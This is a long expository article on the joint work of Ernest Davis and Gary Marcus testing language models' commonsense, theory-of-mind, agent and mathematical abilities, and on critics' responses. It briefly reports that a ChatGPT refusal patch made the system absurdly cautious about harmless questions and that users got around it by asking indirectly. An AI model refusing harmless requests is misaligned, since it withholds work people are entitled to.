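# Ernest Davis and the other co-authors and guest writers of Gary Marcus's newsletter "Marcus on AI"

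## The partnership and its test of GPT-3, 2015 to 2022

In "Marcus on AI", a newsletter on the publishing platform Substack, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the dominant approach to artificial intelligence (AI), large neural networks that learn from data, does not produce systems that people can trust. Marcus writes most posts alone, but some of the most technical ones have a co-author, usually Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU). Davis's *Writings for a general audience* lists eight joint Substack posts, three from October 2023 and five from January to July 2025. The newsletter was once called "The Road to AI We Can Trust", a name that still appears on a post about GPT-4 by Marcus that the computing magazine Communications of the ACM reprinted.

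Davis studied mathematics at MIT, took a doctorate in computer science at Yale in 1984 and has taught at NYU since 1983. Davis specializes in expressing commonsense knowledge in formal logic, with papers that include a 39-page one on pouring liquids and another called "How Does a Box Work?" Marcus is a professor emeritus at NYU who founded two companies, Robust.AI and Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought. The two began publishing together in 2013. Marcus and Davis wrote in *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later* (2025) that Marcus had returned to AI after a long break and went straight to Davis because of Davis's 1990 textbook, *Representations of Commonsense Knowledge*.

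Much of their joint work concerns the large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict text. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions of the next word. Given a user's prompt, the model computes how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No step checks whether the text is true. Marcus and Davis have kept asking whether a system built this way can acquire common sense.

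### The thesis before GPT-3

In *AI's hardest problem?* (2019), Marcus and Davis define common sense as the basic knowledge that we expect ordinary people to have, for instance that people dislike losing money and that a wallet fits in a pocket. Commonsense reasoning means drawing conclusions from such knowledge. *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, their 2015 survey for Communications of the ACM, includes the questions of whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt and whether a pin stuck into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin.

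Programs of the time mostly avoided such questions by matching nearby words. Google Translate correctly used a German verb meaning "to labor" for "The electrician is working" and one meaning "to function" for "The telephone is working." When Davis and Marcus added a few words between the noun and the verb, the program swapped the two German verbs.

Davis and Marcus named five obstacles. Researchers barely understood many of the domains involved, such as everyday biology. Situations that look simple can have a great deal of logical structure. Most everyday conclusions are plausible rather than certain. It is hard to know how general a rule should be, for example whether the pin-and-carrot rule also covers a spade in the ground or a pin in water. Finally, a few situations come up constantly, while a vast number, the "long tail", come up almost never. A robot waiter should not serve wine in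 a glass with a dead cockroach in it, for instance, but people rarely write that down. Davis and Marcus thought the long tail explained why AI often progresses quickly to a mediocre level and slowly after that. They also doubted that collecting facts from web text would suffice, though they found it "remarkable" how far mere patterns of words could go.

Their 2019 book, *Rebooting AI*, proposed a research program based on the diagnosis. According to Princeton Info's *Common Sense Not So Common in AI*, Davis argued that research must include models of understanding, commonsense reasoning, symbolic representation, grammatical structure and respect for what humans know from birth. The program needs its own evidence, because a language model's failure at common sense does not show that a system with hand-written rules would do better. The 2015 survey acknowledged how badly such systems had done.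 Qualitative spatial reasoning, one branch of that work, had produced more than a thousand papers, but very few were connected to any problem that might ever arise.

### "GPT-3, Bloviator"

OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, described GPT-3 in May 2020. With 175 billion parameters, it wrote far more fluently than any earlier system, and some observers wondered whether it was a step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can reason about anything a person can. Marcus and Davis (2020) replied "We doubt it" in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review that August.

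Marcus and Davis wrote the openings of short stories and let GPT-3 continue them. They published examples under six headings: biological, physical, social and psychological reasoning; keeping track of objects and people; and non sequiturs. In the biological example, you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine. You have a bad cold and can't smell anything, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis pointed out that grape juice is not a poison, and a company sells the two juices mixed.

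In the physical example, you are giving a dinner party, and your dining table is wider than the living-room doorway. The prompt ended by stating that to get the table through, "you will have to", and GPT-3 continued by having you remove the door, then cut it in half with a table saw and take away the top half. A person would tip the table on its side or unscrew the legs. Someone who wanted to remove the door would lift it off its hinges, and a table saw can't cut a standing door because the saw is fixed into a bench.

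Marcus and Davis drew a large conclusion from such cases. Their argument runs in six steps:

1. GPT-3's fluency tempts readers to credit it with understanding, so a test should look at whether its continuations fit the everyday world.
2. In every domain that the authors tried, some continuations were absurd.
3. GPT-2, the previous model, had failed in the same ways, and a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit".
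4. The cause is what these systems learn, namely how people use words in relation to other words, and not what the words refer to.
5. Rewording a prompt until the right answer appears does not meet the objection, because nobody knows in advance which wording will work.
6. More data will therefore yield more fluent text but not a system that anyone can trust.

The examples show that GPT-3 gave absurd answers but not how often, and the claim about their cause is an inference from its behavior. The full results, which Marcus and Davis (2020) posted online in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, give that claim some support. They had run the cranberry story with four different additions. With GPT-3 on its most predictable setting, the drinker ended up in the hospital after bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant, and Marcus and Davis scored all three answers as successes.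 In the grape juice version, the drinker died. Together, the four answers suggest that the structure of the story (an accident, a lost sense of smell, a fatal gulp) determined the ending more than the liquid did, which would make the three successes less impressive.

In the article, Marcus and Davis also complained that OpenAI had given journalists access to GPT-3 while putting the two of them off, which they called "a serious breach of scientific ethics". Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague with access, ran the tests for them, but they had to ration their questions. Summers-Stay also contributed the article's comparison of GPT-3 to an improv actor who never breaks character and has only read about the world in books. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had promised them an invitation with "special priority".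 It never came, and they had to wait until OpenAI opened GPT-3 to everyone in November 2021.

### What the 157 tests can support

Summers-Stay ran 157 tests on about 80 distinct prompts. He ran nine of them only at a temperature of zero, at which the model always returns its most likely continuation. He ran each of the others twice, once at zero and once at his preferred settings, which combined a penalty on repetition with a temperature of 0.7, which lets the model pick less likely words. Marcus and Davis graded the results by hand and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 "flawed" answers, meaning nearly right or barely possible.

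They told readers not to rely on those totals, which they called "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard and had first tried each one on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped the prompts that the game handled sensibly and did not record how many there were. Near-duplicates remained in the list because a few prompts had contained typing errors. The 45% figure therefore can't be used to judge how GPT-3 would do on ordinary questions. It is some evidence that the technology was erratic, since the game had failed on all of these prompts and GPT-3 then succeeded in nearly half the runs.

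The magazine printed only a handful of failures, with a link to the complete list. At least two of the six printed examples had succeeded at the other setting. In the dining table example, GPT-3 with Summers-Stay's settings had you take the table apart, which the authors marked as a success. In another example, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. The continuation printed in the article veers off to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America, but at temperature zero the cigarette butt merely got stuck in the glass, which also counted as a success. The grape juice example failed at both settings. None of this was hidden, and Marcus and Davis did say that they had found GPT-3 to be erratic. Still, someone who read only the magazine could easily conclude that GPT-3 cannot do these tasks, rather than that it does them inconsistently.

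### The prompting objection

Marcus and Davis anticipated the objection that GPT-3 might contain the information that grape juice is harmless, but that their prompt had failed to elicit it. To show how a different prompt could change the answer, they introduced the juice story with a few lines explaining that some actions are dangerous and others are fine, then offered two choices, a dangerous mixture or a safe one. GPT-3 chose the safe one, and an optimist would conclude that it had the knowledge all along.

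They answered that you have "no way of knowing in advance" which formulation will succeed. This is decisive for anyone who wants to rely on the system, since a user who already knows the right answer has little need to ask. It is a weaker argument about what GPT-3 had learned. The model's task was to continue a text plausibly, and a story that mentions a blocked nose is usually leading up to trouble, so a human novelist might also have had the drinker die. But one correct choice between two options is weak evidence of knowledge, because a guess would be right half the time.

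The blogger Scott Alexander later argued the point further, using a prompt from an article that Marcus had written alone about GPT-2: "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent". Marcus expected "English", but a later version of GPT-3 wrote "Spanish". Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, defended the model by arguing that Americans don't usually tell one another they are fluent in English, so somebody from New Jersey who mentions fluency probably means another language. When Alexander asked for the most likely first language of a person raised in Trenton, the model answered English. The education researcher Stephen Downes responded differently to the 2020 article. Downes thought the model's mistakes were linguistic ones that happened to match factual errors, and that more data would help. This view directly contradicts the article's sixth step and could be tested on newer models.

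### Alexander's retest and the authors' rerun

Alexander's essay, published in June 2022, began with a bet with a reader about image generators and became a general account of AI criticism. In his account, someone releases a model, and someone else, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at trivial tasks and infers that those tasks need real intelligence. A bigger model of the same kind then does them, and the critics move to harder tasks. As evidence, Alexander ran old prompts through the current GPT-3. It got between five and seven right of nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict one was, and four right of six from the 2020 article. In two of its new answers, the legs were taken off the dining table, and the drinker sipped to see if grape juice had spoiled the taste. In a questionable answer, a lawyer with stained trousers still decided to wear a bathing suit to court, though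 the text now added that this would normally be inappropriate. GPT-3 was plainly wrong on a puzzle about buying a boy named Jack a top, which Marcus and Davis had borrowed from a 1972 doctoral thesis.

Alexander took this to mean that if humans have some ability these models lack, the published failures had not shown what it was. He did not claim to have refuted Marcus.

Marcus answered at once and insisted that Davis share the credit or the blame, because much of what Alexander had attributed to Marcus was joint work. Marcus granted that the chance of a right answer on any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he saw "zero qualitative change" because, in his view, the models had more word sequences to draw on but still no model of the world. Davis asked GPT-3 when Sally's dead cow would be alive again, adding the instruction to think step by step, a popular prompting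 trick at the time. GPT-3's answer was nine months, on the grounds that a new cow must first be born.

Davis and Marcus then reran the whole set, which Alexander had not done. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), they tested the public version on 80 prompts at a temperature of 0.7 and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. They acknowledged that the model had become much less prone to bizarre tangents and that its errors had grown subtler. On a strict count, though, success had risen only from 45% to 50%, and some answers had become worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 gave the correct answer of seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

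They made the good point that Alexander, by retrying only the old failures, could find improvement but never deterioration. The full 2020 list shows that the problem is worse than they said. Two of Alexander's four successes were on the table and lemonade prompts, which GPT-3 had already passed in 2020 at the other setting, so running the old model again might have produced the same two successes.

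Their own comparison also has problems. It compares pooled results from two settings with results from one, on prompts chosen because a relative of the 2020 model had failed them. The authors graded the answers themselves, had a stake in the result, and were strict. They failed one 2022 answer about soup without a spoon only because, after sensibly suggesting asking the waiter for a spoon, it added that one might ask for a fork or a straw. Even with a proper random sample, chance alone could easily produce a five-point gap between groups of this size.

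The change of settings matters most. Separating the physical-reasoning prompts by temperature, with the authors' own grades, gives this:

| Tests | Number | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2020, both settings | 157 | 71 | 70 | 16 |
| All, 2022, temperature 0.7 | 80 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Physical reasoning, 2020, temperature 0 | 22 | 12 | 9 | 1 |
| Physical reasoning, 2020, temperature 0.7 | 21 | 5 | 13 | 3 |
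| Physical reasoning, 2022, temperature 0.7 | 22 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

At a temperature of 0.7, successes on these prompts rose from 5 of 21 in 2020 to 9 of 22 in 2022, a bigger gain than the overall figures suggest. But switching from Summers-Stay's settings to temperature zero had raised the 2020 model's successes from 5 to 12, more than two years of development did at 0.7. Twenty-two prompts are too few to settle which comparison to believe, and other settings differed too. Because the choice of settings can matter that much, neither Alexander's four out of six nor the authors' five points is strong evidence.

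Marcus offered to bet that, given unrestricted access to GPT-4 and assuming that it was basically the same design with more data, he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander (2022), in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, declined because he also expected those failures. He disputed the inference from today's failures to a permanent limit. GPT-2 had about one billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion, while an admittedly "irresponsible" estimate for the human brain is 100 trillion. Alexander asked why, if each model reasons better than the one before, the improvement should stop before reaching human ability.

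Marcus treated a model of the world as something that a system either has or lacks. Alexander thought that enough pattern-matching becomes a world model, in brains as well. He put the questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether she had a world model. One child is weak evidence, but the question is awkward for anyone who infers from a list of wrong answers that a system lacks a faculty. Alexander also gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old, but only a 40% chance of reaching AGI without another paradigm shift.

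### GPT-4 and the old prompts

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. A post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-4 Solves Gary Marcus-Induced Flubs*, reported that GPT-4 answered all 15 prompts from Alexander's essay correctly, including those about the court lawyer and Jack's top. Nine of the prompts came from the GPT-2 article, and GPT-3 had already solved most of those, although the post presented all 15 as problems that had exposed GPT-3's weaknesses. The GPT-4 prompts also included a short instruction to answer concisely, which the 2020 tests had lacked.

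Commenters immediately raised the possibility of data leakage, since the questions had been online for years and GPT-4 might have seen them in training. One doubted that this would help, because the blog posts reproduced only GPT-3's wrong continuations. But the 2020 article had explained the right answers next to the wrong ones, including tipping the table on its side, and Alexander's essay had printed several correct continuations with check marks, so leakage was possible. Another commenter reworded a couple of the examples and found that GPT-4 did just as well. This is evidence against memorization as the whole explanation, though it comes from only about two informal trials.

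Downes and Alexander forecast more accurately for the six prompts from the magazine. The result does not cover most of the 2020 collection, including four prompts about what an astronaut on the Moon would see during an eclipse, which GPT-3 had failed in all eight attempts.

Marcus agreed that there was "zero doubt" that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3, but within days he pointed out a new weakness, that it had trouble with questions about the third word or letter of a sentence. Commenters attributed this to the way such models split text into chunks before processing it. Picking out a word by position is not the physical, temporal or causal reasoning that Marcus had offered to bet on. One commenter wanted more than new examples, arguing that if a class of problems will stay hard for these models, somebody should be able to build a benchmark on which they keep struggling year after year. The 2020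 prompts could not serve as that benchmark. Marcus and Davis had warned from the start that the collection was too haphazard to measure progress, and when they turned to ChatGPT in January 2023, they again began by collecting errors.

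## ChatGPT's errors, common sense and agents, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and more than a million people tried it within days. Marcus and Davis responded in January 2023 with *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say the Darndest Things*, a post that Communications of the ACM reprinted. They thought ChatGPT, which OpenAI had built on GPT-3, was no more intelligent than earlier versions of GPT-3, and wrote that it made "all the same kinds of mistakes".

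The post gives examples of seven kinds of error. ChatGPT couldn't reliably count to four, do one-digit arithmetic inside a simple word problem or work out the order of events in a story. It reasoned badly about the physical world and about how people's thoughts fit their characters. It made things up, which is now usually called hallucination, and some of its output was racist or sexist. OpenAI quickly patched the racist and sexist output with a canned refusal, which some users got around by asking indirectly. The patch also made ChatGPT absurdly cautious about harmless questions.

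### The public collection of errors

Marcus and Davis gave three reasons why it is hard to find out what such a system can do. First, its output varies at random. The question "What will be the gender of the first U.S. President?" had produced right answers, wrong answers and evasions. Second, outsiders can't see the training data. Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues had shown that LLMs do arithmetic more accurately with numbers that are common in their training text, such as 24, than with rarer ones, such as 23, so a correct answer may only reflect a very similar example in that data. Third, the range of possible questions is unlimited. Marcus and Davis had spent three years thinking up tests, some of them on simple arithmetic, and had never thought to check whether the models could count.

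These are good reasons to distrust a single correct answer. The same caution applies to a single wrong answer because the output is random, and the post does say that its own examples might come out right on another try.

To address this, they set up a public database to collect large numbers of errors made by ChatGPT and other LLMs. They worked with Jim Hendler, William Hsu, Evelina Leivada, Vered Shwartz and Michael Witbrock, and Michael Ma provided technical help. Contributors had to name the model, describe the error, supply the text or a screenshot, and give an email address, which the site did not publish. The organizers accepted nearly everything, including examples they did not find fully convincing.

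They left out correct answers because another site, ShareGPT, already collected ChatGPT conversations of all kinds. The database could therefore show the variety of errors but not their frequency. ShareGPT couldn't show their frequency either, because its users also chose what to post.

A public list of errors also soon loses its value as a test. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes a problem called "training away". A company that runs a closed model may update it on the questions researchers send in, so the model does better on a retest without necessarily improving at anything else. Writing new questions doesn't solve this, because the company receives those too.

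### Kosinski's theory-of-mind tests

A month after the ChatGPT post, the dispute moved from how to interpret wrong answers to how to interpret right ones. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want, and children usually develop it at about four or five. Michal Kosinski, a computational psychologist at Stanford, reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) that the newest version of GPT-3 did as well as nine-year-olds on a standard test of theory of mind.

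To pass the test, a model must distinguish the facts of a story from a character's false belief about them. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag that she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate", and she reads the label but can't see inside. The model then had to complete several sentences about the story. It gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% as what Sam believes is in the bag before she opens it, and "popcorn" a probability of 100% as what she sees when she looks inside.

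Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 such tasks. Half had misleading labels, and in the other half somebody moved an object while its owner was away. Kosinski also gave the model a reversed version of each task, with chocolate in a bag marked "popcorn". He counted a task as solved only if the model got all six answers right. An early version of the largest GPT-3 model solved about 30% of the tasks, the January 2022 version 70% and the November 2022 version 93%.

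Marcus and Davis answered in *How Not to Test GPT-3*, which Communications of the ACM ran with the subtitle "Why doing psychology on large language models is harder than you might think." They objected that psychologists had been writing about these tests for decades and that GPT's training data probably included some of the articles. Gilson (2023), in *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans*, quoted them as saying that GPT "may have memorized the answer[s]". Kosinski replied that the stories were new.

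New stories rule out word-for-word copying, but a model could still apply a learned pattern, such as that whoever left the room will look in the wrong place. OpenAI's models do seem to have encountered stories like these in training. *ToMBench* (2024), a later benchmark for theory of mind, includes a check in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, given the best-known story of this type, produced text that closely matched the published test.

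Marcus and Davis also offered counterexamples, which were weaker. In one, Anne leaves a bookmark in *The Fellowship of the Ring*, and her brother moves it while she is out of the room. ChatGPT said that she would expect it at the new page. Readers of Marcus's newsletter pointed out that Anne could see where the bookmark was once she came back. When one reader removed her return from the story, ChatGPT answered correctly. Another repeated the test word for word in Spanish and got a correct but hedged answer. A third complained that the post did not report the temperature setting, which affects how random the output is. Marcus and Davis had warned about random output a month earlier, and it was now a problem for their own evidence.

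### Ullman's alterations and what followed

The Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman ran a more careful version of the attack in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He took Kosinski's stories, changed a detail or two so that Sam no longer had reason to expect chocolate, and used the same GPT-3.5 model and prompts.

| The popcorn story | Probability that GPT-3.5 continued "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate" |
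|---|---|
| Original story | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In the other type of story, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is at school. When asked where Mark thought the cat was, the model gave the basket as its answer, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

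Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 times 261, nobody should conclude that it is 99% of the way to multiplying, because it has probably memorized answers. The comparison is fair when the altered question needs only the ability being tested, which is uncertain for the transparent bag. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that learned only from text has never seen a transparent bag, so it might be ignorant about plastic rather than minds, though that would not explain its failure when Sam cannot read.

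The results were also very sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Ullman first reported that the model had also failed a second, less direct prompt about the transparent bag. He later found that it had preferred "popcorn", and traced the original result to an extra space before one sentence. The correction slightly improves GPT-3.5's score, but a model whose answer about Sam's beliefs depends on a stray space can hardly be tracking those beliefs reliably.

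Kosinski then revised the test in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), adding stories in which the character's belief is true, for example because she has looked inside the bag or a cousin has told her what it contains. A model now had to get all 16 answers right to pass a task. The version of GPT-3 that had solved 93% of the original tasks solved 20% of these. Stricter scoring explains part of the drop, but the critics were right that the first result was inflated. Kosinski thanked them for helping to improve the method.

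GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-olds. It passed the control with the cousin, which closely resembles the trusted-friend story that GPT-3.5 had failed. GPT-4 probably didn't succeed by remembering the exact stories. An assistant wrote them in August 2021 and the models' training data ended before that September, though Kosinski revised the stories in 2023.

Three years later, results were still mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but that small changes of format still cause errors and that a model which correctly states what someone believes does not always act accordingly. The survey also describes a 2024 experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who examined the internal activity of two small models as they processed false-belief stories. From this activity, the researchers could identify separately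 what the character believed and what was actually true. This is some evidence against Marcus and Davis's 2020 explanation that such systems learn only how words relate to other words.

### Cicero and the posts of October 2023

Marcus and Davis have been more positive about systems that contain more than a language model. In November 2022 they wrote a largely favorable post about Cicero, a Meta program that played the negotiation game Diplomacy at a human level. In the post, *What Does Meta AI's Diplomacy-Winning Cicero Mean for AI?*, subtitled "It's not all about scaling", they gave much of the credit to game theory, which Cicero used to choose its strategy.

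Davis lists three more joint posts from October 2023. *Hello, Multimodal Hallucinations* extended the complaint about invented output to systems that handle images as well as text. *Getting GPT to work with external tools is harder than you think* warned against assuming that other software would easily make up for an LLM's weaknesses. *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* rejected claims that artificial general intelligence had arrived.

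### Three shortcuts to common sense

Marcus and Davis stated their case most generally in *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, published in January 2025. They credited John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", with identifying the problem in 1959. They then reviewed three approaches that had become popular in the previous 15 years and judged all of them inadequate.

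The first is physical simulation, using the kind of software that moves objects in a video game. Davis and Marcus argued that it works well only when four conditions hold: the task is to predict something, there is an accurate physical model, detailed information about shapes and materials is available, and a precise prediction is useful. Everyday reasoning often fails to meet at least one of these conditions. You know that the marbles in a closed box will still be there after you carry it upstairs, but a simulator would need the size and position of every marble. Davis and Marcus had built a logical model of reasoning about containers that could work without such details. They admitted that it was "hardly elegant" and covered one small part of the problem.

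Another hope was that common sense would emerge in LLMs trained on enough text. Marcus and Davis conceded that recent models no longer made GPT-3's specific mistakes. But Davis had tested a newer OpenAI model and found that it confused the upswing of a pendulum with the downswing, and two objects moving apart with two moving together. It also had an astronaut on the far side of the Moon looking at the Earth, which is never visible from there. Davis had recorded much the same mistake from GPT-3 in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), on a question about an eclipse. He described the 2022 examples as somewhat cherry-picked, so the two examples can't give a rate of failure, but they do show that one error persisted through more than two years of larger models.

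The remaining approach was to use video generators as models of the physical world. The investor Marc Andreessen had said that OpenAI's Sora "actually understands 3D physical reality". Marcus and Davis replied with Sora's botched videos of a person blowing out a candle and someone tearing a sheet of paper in half. They argued that a game engine keeps track of separate objects with definite properties, whereas Sora produces only a stream of images, which they compared to a collage. They saw little reason to think that a robot could use Sora to guide its movements.

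The authors repeat much of their 2020 argument here. They find absurdities in output that looks good at a glance, attribute them to surface patterns, and expect no cure from more data of the same kind. They also quote their old verdict on GPT-3's "tunnel-vision understanding of how words relate to one another". They no longer argue that a new model fails in the same ways as the last one. Instead, they make a claim that is harder to test: "Any one example can be fixed, but examples keep rolling in".

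### The forecast about agents

In the post, Marcus and Davis also expected a major focus of 2025 to be AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf, such as operating websites or editing files. They predicted that agents would not work well without major progress in common sense, which "may require wholesale revisions in how AI is approached".

Their main evidence was TheAgentCompany, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon and other institutions with 175 office tasks, such as arranging meetings, analyzing spreadsheets and reimbursing travel. The best model, Claude 3.5, completed 24%. Marcus and Davis were more interested in how the agents failed. One had to write its answers to a ".docx" file and filled it with plain text instead of creating a Word document. Another asked a simulated colleague whom to meet next, was told to introduce itself to Chen Xinyi, and ended the task without doing so.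 A third couldn't find the right person on the company's chat system, so it gave another user that person's name.

These are real and funny failures of common sense, but they have little to do with pendulums or the Moon. An agent could learn the conventions of offices and file formats and still be hopeless at reasoning about objects in space, so better office work would not settle the larger argument.

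### The graph of task lengths

In April 2025 Marcus and Davis criticized a widely shared graph that was being used as evidence of fast progress. *The latest AI scaling graph* explained that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had timed human experts on software tasks and then rated each model by the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. This was 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 1.7 hours for OpenAI's o3. Marcus and Davis admired the tasks, one of which took experts almost 24 hours, but thought that the graph's vertical axis, which showed task length in human time, made little sense. The time people need to count words depends mostly on the length of the passage, so one reasonable set of counting and question-answering tasks might put GPT-4 at 30 seconds and another at 20 minutes. They also objected that METR's publicity and its fans had applied a result about software to thinking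 in general. They acknowledged that METR's technical paper was more careful. It discussed whether the tasks were representative and justified human time as an approximate measure of how messy a task is. Other defenders of the graph say that it shows an observed trend and doesn't need a theory behind it. They compare it to scaling laws, the regular way in which an LLM's prediction errors shrink as the model grows.

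So far the trend has favored the defenders. In May 2026 Marcus put the latest figure at 16 hours in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. The figure had risen from 1.7 hours in about 13 months, doubling roughly every four months. The journalist Derek Thompson gives a similar doubling time of three to four months. Marcus and Davis had called it "misguided" to predict future abilities from the graph, but extending the line for software tasks would have predicted later results well.

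Models may have seen solutions to some of METR's tasks in training, a weakness in the measurements that the 2025 post did not stress. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, METR acknowledges that about 34% of the tasks in the collection behind most of its data have public solutions. It is unclear how many of those tasks METR used for the graph.

In 2026, Marcus himself objected to the 50% threshold. Someone who checks every result can make good use of an agent that succeeds half the time, but nobody could leave it to work alone. METR also publishes task lengths for 80% success, which are much shorter.

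### Agents in 2026

The Remote Labor Index avoids some of these problems because it evaluates finished work. It tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In May 2026 Marcus guessed that Mythos, then Anthropic's strongest model, would score under 20% and perhaps under 10%. His guess still allowed for fast improvement, since even 10% would have been four times the best score seven months earlier.

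Agents succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects, which fitted the forecast for 2025. That result is too old to show how agents perform at the end of 2026, and for Mythos there is only a guess. METR's graph has newer and more favorable figures, which show an agent finishing half of the software tasks that take an expert 16 hours. Such an agent is plainly useful. But METR's tasks can come with very detailed instructions, 3,000 words in one case, so they may require less common sense than the request that the agent with the Word file mishandled.

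It is unclear whether this contradicts the forecast, because Marcus and Davis did not say what success rate would count as working well or how to measure progress in common sense. If better agents count as proof of better common sense, no result could prove the forecast wrong. The forecast would have been more precise if it had included a number, or a list of physical and spatial questions that agents had to answer first. The Remote Labor Index can't replace such a list, because it covers only work that people do on a computer. Marcus also expected no meaningful improvement in physical jobs, and neither the index nor METR's graph tests that.

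Marcus argues that AI has already moved to a different approach. In the May 2026 post he attributes much of the recent progress to symbolic tools around the models, such as code interpreters and programs that verify results. He counts this as a success for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, logic or search. If he is right, the agents' gains fit the view that he and Davis have held since before GPT-3, but fit less well with the pair's October 2023 warning that getting GPT to work with external tools would be hard. Marcus expects such methods to work best in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer.

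## Olympiad mathematics, 2025 to 2026

Davis has tested LLMs on mathematics and science since the summer of 2023, at first with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. In *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, Davis and Aaronson (2023) gave 105 original problems at high school and college level to GPT-4. It could use either Wolfram Alpha, a calculation engine, or Code Interpreter, which let it write and run Python programs. Both plug-ins helped, but GPT-4 often failed to phrase problems in a way that got useful answers from them.

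In September 2024 Davis tried the same problems on o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, found that it did far better, with neither add-on. These are the completely correct answers:

| Problem set | Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview |
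|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Numerical | 32 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| Calculation-Free | 53 | 28 | 31 | 48 |
| Motivated Numerical | 20 | 13 | 12 | 18 |
| All | 105 | 47 | 53 | 90 |

The count of 90 correct answers is slightly generous. Twelve of the problems each name three cities and ask whether a trip through them runs clockwise or counterclockwise. Davis ran only three of these and, because o1-preview's method worked, credited it with the other nine. He also described mistakes on three numerical problems but did not count them as errors. Even if those three answers and the nine he didn't test were all wrong, o1-preview would still have 78 correct.

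The model took each city's longitude as x and its latitude as y, then applied the "shoelace" formula, which adds up x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ for each pair of successive cities and halves the total. A positive result means the trip runs counterclockwise. This method treats the Earth as a flat map cut at the 180° line, so Davis suggested San Francisco, Tokyo and Perth as a trip on which it would fail.

Most of the remaining errors involved spatial reasoning. In one problem, Joe says that he lives 1,000 miles from Walden Pond, that Beth lives 1,000 miles from Lake Michigan, and that the two of them live 10 miles apart. o1-preview wrongly answered that this was impossible. The problems had been online for a year, but Davis doubted that data leakage explained much of the improvement. He compared the model's performance on these problems to that of a strong mathematics or physics major with a calculator and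 Wikipedia.

### AlphaGeometry2

In three posts of 2025 that list Davis as first author, he and Marcus turned from his own problems to contests. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which high school students write proofs. AlphaGeometry2, a system from Google DeepMind, solves the IMO's geometry problems. Davis and Marcus (2025), in *AlphaGeometry2*, welcomed it as a flagship of neurosymbolic AI. Their example of a theorem, that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, shows how the parts fit together:

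1. A person translates the problem into the system's notation: A, B and C are points, AB equals AC, and the goal is to prove that angle ABC equals angle ACB.
2. A symbolic engine applies the rules of school geometry and derives what it can.
3. If the goal is still out of reach, a language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as the midpoint D of BC.
4. The engine tries again. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the two angles match.

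People had built engines like this since the late 1950s, but nobody had found a good way to choose the extra points and lines. DeepMind trained its language model to choose them, using a huge set of automatically generated proofs. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false proof, because the engine derives every step.

DeepMind tested AlphaGeometry2 on the 50 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. It solved 42, or 84%, against an average of 81.8% for human gold medalists and 67.8% for silver medalists. But people had translated the problems from English by hand. When DeepMind tried to automate the translation, it succeeded on only 30 problems, so Davis and Marcus calculated that a system working from the English text could solve at most 60%. Such a system would solve at least 22 problems, or 44%, even if all eight that AlphaGeometry2 failed on were among the 30. The average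 for bronze medalists is 54.2%.

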